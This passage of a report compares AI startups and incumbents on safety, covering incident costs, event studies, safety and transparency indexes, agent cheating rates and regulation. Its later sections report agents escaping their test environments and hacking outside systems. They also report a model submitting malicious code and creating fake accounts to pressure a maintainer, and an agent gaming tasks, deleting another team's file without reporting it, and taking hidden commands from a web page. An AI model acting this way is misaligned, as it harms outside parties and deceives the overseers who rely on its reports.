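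Growing first and spending on safety later worked for Lovable because it survived long enough to pay for the fixes. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) lists tools for running software securely among the features the company had been building since December. Founders could take that order as a rule, but it is dangerous for a startup whose first serious mistake could injure someone.

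### When an owner gives up, and when the accounts are false

Cruise is the clearest case of a single incident closing a business. In October 2023 another car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars that month. Regulators objected partly because Cruise had not made clear to them at first that its car had dragged her. The chief executive resigned in November, and a year later General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

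Regulators acted before customers had much time to react. Waymo, Cruise's main rival in San Francisco, kept its permits and continued to expand. This supports the idea that a careful company can gain a lasting advantage over a careless one, although Waymo gained its advantage because the state removed a competitor. Waymo also had the money to move slowly because it belongs to Google's parent company.

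General Motors had other reasons to stop, including the cost of catching up with Waymo. An independent company might have found a new investor, or it might have run out of money much sooner. Most AI startups also don't need a permit to sell their product, so a regulator can't stop them as quickly.

Some reported AI startup scandals don't involve safety. Builder.ai, a British company that promised to make app-building easy, became insolvent in 2025 after it sharply reduced its reported sales figures and a lender seized most of its cash. Its investors and creditors were misled about money, not harmed by an unsafe product. Counting its collapse as a safety failure would overstate what the case shows about how much safety matters to survival.

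### What share prices show about incidents

A few famous cases can't show how much an average incident costs. Economists often estimate this with an event study, which compares a company's share price after bad news with what it would probably have been without the news.

Suppose a company's shares usually rise 1.2% on a day when the market rises 1%. On the day of a data breach, the market rises 1% but the shares fall 3%. The abnormal return is −3% − 1.2% = −4.2%. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days and average them across many companies. Averaging should cancel out unrelated news, as long as that news is as likely to be good as bad.

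Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) used this method with a three-day window to study cyber incidents at listed companies between 2012 and 2022, and found losses similar to those in earlier research. They chose listed companies because these have public financial information and, they argue, are a good guide to the costs that other organisations bear.

The average effect of a cyber incident on market value may be weaker than it first appears. The usual calculation puts the loss at about $123 million for the median listed American company, but the effect across all companies is no longer statistically significant once researchers correct for biases in the method. Some incidents are clearly expensive, so the average may combine a few large losses with many small ones.

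There is less evidence on AI failures. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms* (2024) covers five American companies and finds an average short-term fall of 21.04%. With so few companies, a single disaster can determine the average. Four falls of 2% and one of 97% would also average 21%. The companies with incidents also had lower cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than those without. The incidents may have weakened them, or companies that were already weak may have been more careless.

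Researchers looked at a larger set of 120 AI failures at listed companies and found that small companies' shares fell further than large companies'. If the pattern continued down to private startups, they would have the most to lose. But small listed companies differ from startups in more than size. They have usually been through years of audits, and their investors can sell their shares within seconds.

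None of these studies covers private young companies, and event studies can't easily be extended to them because startups have no daily share price. Investors may value a startup only once a year, when it raises money, and by then many other things have changed. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Lovable exposed its users' data and greatly increased its revenue, and its value doubled. Comparing the two valuations can't separate the effect of the data exposure from that of the revenue growth.

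A share price can also fall when no customers leave, because shareholders may expect a fine, a lawsuit or higher spending on security. In a survey that the RAND Corporation published in 2016, about 11% of people affected by a breach said they had stopped dealing with the company. Those answers were about breaches in general, so they may not apply to AI startups, whose customers can often cancel with a click and may have fewer reasons to trust the company.

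If a startup with 15 customers paying $25,000 a year lost 11% of them, it would lose about $41,000 a year, a sixth of a safety engineer's salary. Preventing that 11% loss would justify hiring the engineer only if the company had more than $2 million in revenue and an incident was certain without the engineer. If the chance of an incident were 10% a year, the company would need more than $20 million in revenue. Fines, legal costs and lost investment could change this calculation completely, which is another reason to think they matter more than lost customers.

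### Why startups fail anyway

Most startups that fail have never been in the news for harming anyone. In the United States, about half of new businesses close within five years. That figure includes restaurants and shops, so it is only a rough guide to AI companies, which can raise more money but also spend it faster.

In 2021 the research company CB Insights examined 111 failed startups, many of which gave more than one reason for failing. It found that 38% had run out of cash or failed to raise more, 35% had built something the market didn't need, and 18% had legal or regulatory problems. Those legal or regulatory problems could include safety failures, but also disputes over patents or licences. The figures come largely from founders' own explanations, and founders may prefer to blame the market.

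The explanation "ran out of cash" can also leave out an earlier cause. Suppose a newspaper reports that a startup's chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. Two hospitals postpone their purchases, an investor decides to wait, and the company closes six months later. Its founder could truthfully say it ran out of cash. A study that counted only the final cause would miss the incident, while a journalist might blame the incident alone.

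#### A failure rate needs a comparison

Counting how many AI startups failed after a press incident doesn't show how such incidents affect survival, because journalists pay more attention to startups that are already less likely to fail. In an invented example, journalists closely follow 200 of 1,000 AI startups and mostly ignore the other 800, which have less money and fail more often.

| | Well-known startups | Obscure startups |
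|---|---|---|
| Number of startups | 200 | 800 |
| Share that fails without an incident | 20% | 60% |
| Share that fails after an incident | 30% | 70% |
| Startups with an incident | 20 | 80 |
| Incidents that the press reports | 20 | 10 |

Newspapers report incidents at 30 startups, 20 well-known and 10 obscure. Six of the well-known startups and seven of the obscure ones later fail, which is 13 of the 30, or 43%. That rate alone does not prove that bad publicity is dangerous.

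Among the 900 startups without an incident, 36 well-known ones and 432 obscure ones fail, a total of 468, or 52%. An incident raises the risk of failure by 10 percentage points for both kinds of company, but comparing the overall failure rates, 43% with an incident and 52% without, suggests that it lowers the risk. The comparison is misleading because the press mostly reports incidents at companies that were likely to survive anyway.

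Journalists may well have written about Replit's and Lovable's mistakes because the companies were already large and growing fast, which would make their strong growth afterwards unsurprising. A startup with four customers could lose all of them after a similar mistake without any press coverage.

A study can also overstate the harm that incidents do to startups. A startup that is running out of money may dismiss its safety staff, release an untested product and then have an incident, but it would probably have failed even if the product had worked. A fair study would therefore match each startup that had an incident with others of the same age, funding and growth just before the incident. It would also need to find incidents through sources other than newspapers, such as insurance claims or mandatory reports to a regulator.

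Researchers would need nearly 400 startups with incidents and as many without to reliably detect a rise in the failure rate from 50% to 60%. Six famous cases can show how an incident may lead to failure, but not how often it does.

### When agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other systems

Some of the most alarming AI incidents of 2026 involved companies that were in no danger of closing. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked other systems. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards for the test, and said no harm resulted.

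By mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's record share sale still went ahead a month later. Investors may have thought the incidents were minor, expected the company to handle them well, or been more interested in its revenue.

Customers had little reason to leave over the break-ins. The victims were outsiders, as they are with Clearview, and the incidents happened during testing. Both leading developers had similar incidents, so switching between them would not have been an obvious improvement.

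Regulators may still fine the companies. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts this kind of testing as research. If the Act applies, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion, which is less than 1% of the investor money it had left before it went public.

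## Startups and incumbents compared on safety practice

A startup can honestly sell itself as the safer choice only if it is safer than the established companies it competes with. Several groups now grade AI companies on safety and openness, and one has begun to publish how often the companies' models cheat. But nobody has graded a representative sample of startups, and the comparison depends heavily on which companies we call startups.

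### Who counts as a startup

Anthropic, founded in 2021, is only about a year older than the average company in Bessen and colleagues' startup survey was when surveyed, but it is worth more than a trillion dollars. OpenAI started in 2015 and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, in 2023. All three have the customers, revenue and name recognition of an incumbent, but not long ago each was a newcomer competing with Google.

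We can sort companies by current size or by age, and the two methods give different answers. Neither covers the early-stage startups in the claim, because every company graded below is famous, rich or both. The grades are therefore better evidence about young model developers than about a company with twelve employees.

### Grades for nine model developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the newest grades. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine developers up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in six areas, which cover 37 indicators such as tests for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers. Each expert graded the areas closest to their own work and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to points, from 4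 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each area and then across the areas.

| Company | Started | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1998 (Google) | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 2004 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 1999 (Alibaba) | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 2023 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 0.47 | F |
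| Mistral | 2023 | 0.33 | F |

If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI count as incumbents because of their size, incumbents take the top four places and average 1.63, compared with 0.56 for the startups, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI count as startups because of their age, startups take the top two places and the bottom three. The averages are then close, at 1.21 for the six startups and 1.40 for Google, Meta and Alibaba.

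Age alone is a weak guide to a company's safety score. The three companies that started in 2023 rank lowest, but Anthropic outranks five older companies. The rank correlation between age and score is about 0.56, where 1 means that older companies always outrank younger ones and 0 means no relationship. With only nine companies, a correlation below about 0.7 could plausibly be due to chance. Ranks also change quickly, while the order of the companies by age stays the same. Since the winter edition, Meta has risen from sixth to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh.

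The grades partly measure how much a company cooperates. The five companies that answered the institute's 35-question survey are also the top five. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also fills gaps in the public record and is itself an indicator. A hospital choosing software to write medical notes has little use for another indicator, which is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

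The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and struggles to tell a secretive company from a careless one. If small companies publish less because they have fewer people to write things down, its method will make them look less safe than they are.

Even the leaders got no higher than a D+ from the experts for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) raises the concern that voluntary commitments are eroding before governments have replaced them. The four companies include two young ones and two older ones, so age doesn't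 explain the retreat either.

### What companies disclose

Young companies ranked both near the top and at the bottom of *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they make public about their training data, their models and how the models are used. IBM, founded in 1911, came first with 95. The only others in the top group were Writer, founded in 2020, and AI21 Labs, founded in 2017. Midjourney and xAI, also young, tied for last with 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle.

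The type of customer a company serves seems to matter more than the company's age. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) were considerably more open than those selling to consumers or to both. This fits the evidence that business buyers ask for documents before they sign. But the group has only four companies, and one of them, Amazon, ranked in the middle.

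The effort a company puts into reporting also affects its score. Seven companies wrote their own transparency reports, and the researchers had to collect the information on the other six, including all three in the bottom group. If documenting each indicator took half a day, the full list would occupy one employee for ten weeks, or about 2% of a year's work at a company of ten people and 0.002% at a company of 10,000.

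Openness has not been stable in any kind of company. Of the six developers in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the most open in 2023 and the least open in 2025, while AI21 Labs rose from 25 points to 66. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues also rewrote many of the indicators, and some of the fall may be because the new ones are harder to meet.

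The index gives developers points for revealing things like how much water they used in training or how they organise their staff, so a transparent company isn't necessarily a safe one. A developer that fully described its weak safeguards could outscore one that kept strong safeguards secret. The index is better evidence on whether buyers can tell which products are safer, and for most developers it appears they can't.

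Wan and colleagues suggest that the large developers want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a very high one. If openness about safety won many customers, we would expect at least one of these developers to compete on it.

### Paperwork and test results for AI agents

The gap between having safety documents and publishing safety test results is widest for AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded public information about 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. Half of the agents' developers referred to a safety framework, and only five agents had no documented compliance standard such as SOC 2. But the developers of 25 agents had disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Staufer and colleagues call this a weaker form of safety-washing, in which companies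 publish general principles but hold back the evidence needed to judge the risk.

Large AI companies reported the most safety information. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety categories, while the agents from two young companies, Manus and Moonshot AI, had information in only one.

Established software companies were not much better, however. Agents that automate office work, which include products from SAP, Salesforce and IBM, lacked 66% of the safety information, compared with 44% for chat agents. HubSpot, which has sold business software since 2006, has security certificates for its agent builder and paid a firm to try to break into it, but published neither the method nor the results. It also leaves many safeguards to its customers. Detailed safety reports therefore seem to come from companies that train leading models, whether old or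 young, and much less often from companies that build products on those models.

Comet, a browser agent from Perplexity, which was founded in 2022, fits the sceptics' picture of startups better. It gives users almost no chance to step in while it carries out tasks, and Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of it. Security researchers found that a malicious web page could covertly give it commands.

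A company may test for safety and keep the results private, so missing information doesn't prove that it did no safety work. The index also leaves out obscure startups. To qualify, an agent needed heavy search traffic, a popular open-source project, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or appeared on one of several lists of major AI companies. Staufer and colleagues warn that smaller agents may show different patterns.

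### How often AI agents cheat

On 1 December the startup Gray Swan, which tests AI systems, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* to measure how models behave. One of its tests measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, defeating the purpose of the task and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

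| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Company age cannot explain these results, and a buyer would learn less from it than from the name of the model. Google's two models are almost 55 percentage points apart, more than the 50 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. Gemini 3.8 Flash is from an earlier generation, and Google uses the Flash name for its faster, cheaper models. Gray Swan lists a third Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, at 18.6%. At Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%.

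Small differences in the ranking may be due to chance. Faisal reports a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so it is hard to be sure that Anthropic's best models cheat less than Gemini 4 Neon. The order also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in outside documents.

Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is a good reason for other testers to repeat a result that puts OpenAI first. A low score also doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July then attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

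For application startups, the most useful lesson is that the choice of model matters a great deal. A two-person company that builds on GPT-6.2 Astra starts from a cheating rate of about 1% without employing any safety researchers. If it picks Gemini 3.8 Flash to save money, it starts from more than 60%. The startup's own instructions and tools will change these rates, so it still has to test the finished product. Choosing a model that cheats less makes the product safer, but it doesn't give the startup a lasting advantage, because rivals can use the same model.

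### Policies, staff and results in ordinary companies

Most companies that use AI never appear in an index. The broadest evidence on them is a review by Deng and colleagues of research up to August 2025. They found that industry practitioners who build AI had become more aware of responsible practices, that this work had become more routine, and that toolkits and guidelines were more widely used. Practitioners often lacked training, support from their organisation and tools suited to their product.

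The review can't show how much more trouble startups have with this work than large companies do. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Only two included a controlled experiment, and only nine had participants from Asia. The studies are good evidence of what staff find difficult, but they don't measure whether a large company's product harms fewer people than a small one's.

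Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* also describes uneven progress. More organisations are adopting responsible AI policies, but responsible AI work is not keeping up with the spread of AI.

A safety policy, a safety team and a good test result are different things, so survey comparisons by company size need careful reading. Larger companies will nearly always look better on questions such as whether they have dedicated safety staff, even if they try less hard. Suppose everyone at a ten-person startup spends one day in ten on testing. The startup devotes 10% of its working time to safety but would answer "no". A company of 10,000 with 50 safety specialists devotes 0.5% and would answer "yes".

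The three measures can diverge widely among model developers. xAI has published a safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there and no procedure that ties a breach of the framework's limits to a release decision. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in half of its test runs. Google DeepMind has a framework and publishes safety research, but the cheating rates of Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Meta's written whistleblower policy looks reasonable, but the institute says the company undermines it by enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism.

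Reviewers can disagree even about whether a company has a safety policy. Staufer and colleagues found a safety framework at only one of the Chinese developers they studied, Z.ai, but the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Z.ai that met its definition. A policy is also the easiest of the three to produce, so it is probably the worst guide to how a company behaves.

### Why a gap could run either way

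Startups are at a disadvantage to incumbents on safety practice. They have few staff, rarely employ a lawyer who knows AI regulation, and may need to release a product before the next funding round. Much safety work also costs about the same whatever a company's size, so it takes a larger share of a startup's budget.

Theory predicts that incumbents will take more care than startups because they have a valuable reputation to protect and enough money to pay damages. But they also have more layers of management, and the Future of Life Institute could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind can stop a release without the agreement of senior executives. A startup's founder can stop a release in an afternoon, but also has to explain the delay to investors and may be the only person with the authority to insist on it. This problem can persist as a company grows, as it has at OpenAI, where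 leaders can still overrule the safety advisers.

An established company usually has older products still in use. If Google withdrew a model that cheats, customers who had built software on it would have to rebuild and retest it. A startup with one product and fifteen customers can replace its model over a weekend.

Control over the whole system can matter more for safety than a company's size. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT Agent and the model behind it, so it can design safeguards for the two together. Staufer and colleagues note that most developers of chat agents cannot do this because they depend on another company's model. HubSpot has the same limitation despite its size, as does nearly every application startup.

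### Laws and pledges that depend on size

The newest AI laws impose most of their requirements on the largest developers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then test the model for serious dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Developers of smaller general-purpose models mostly have to supply documentation.

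California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must all publish basic information about new models and report critical incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, must publish a safety framework. Training with that much computing power costs far more than early-stage startups have, so the law covers almost none of them.

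Application startups face different rules because the AI Act also regulates particular uses. For example, software that screens job applicants can fall under strict requirements even if its maker has only five employees. Small companies do face lower maximum fines for most breaches. Their limit is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, while a large company's is the higher of the two.

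On 3 December the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. The commitments are voluntary, but they could matter for xAI, because its owner, SpaceX, has now promised the kind of team that the Future of Life Institute could not find at xAI in June.

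Signing a pledge hasn't always changed what young companies do. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Mistral and Z.ai both joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which asked developers to publish a safety framework. Two years later, the institute was still urging both to publish a full one. Mistral also came last in the index, although it is based in the European Union, which has some of the world's strictest AI rules. Many of those rules are new, so later editions of the index will be a fairer test of whether they work.

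### Whether newcomers face weaker scrutiny

In their model of market entry, Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that newcomers can be less safe than incumbents without being penalized for it. This is true in law for small model developers, which fall below the regulatory thresholds in Europe and California. Little-known companies also get less public scrutiny. All three indexes exclude them by design, and Gray Swan tests mainly the leading models.

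The assumption holds less well when a company handles customers' data or serves vulnerable people. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's owner, and state attorneys general pursued Character.AI, although both were young companies. Business customers can also send a startup the same security questionnaire they send Microsoft, and they may be more suspicious of the startup's answers because they don't know the company.

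It is also unclear whether weaker scrutiny leads to worse practice. The low grades of xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral are what the model would predict for newcomers, but all three are among the most closely watched young companies in the world, so a lack of attention can hardly be the whole reason. Jagadeesan and colleagues' argument about public pressure implies that a newcomer will face more of it as it grows, yet xAI's grade fell while Grok was gaining users. Anthropic, by contrast, adopted stricter policies than its larger rivals while it was small and no law required it to.

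Weak outside scrutiny may hurt careful startups the most. An independent index could show customers that a small company is safer than a famous one, but indexes grade only companies that are already famous or nearly so. Other startups have to pay for their own audits and hope that buyers trust the auditor.
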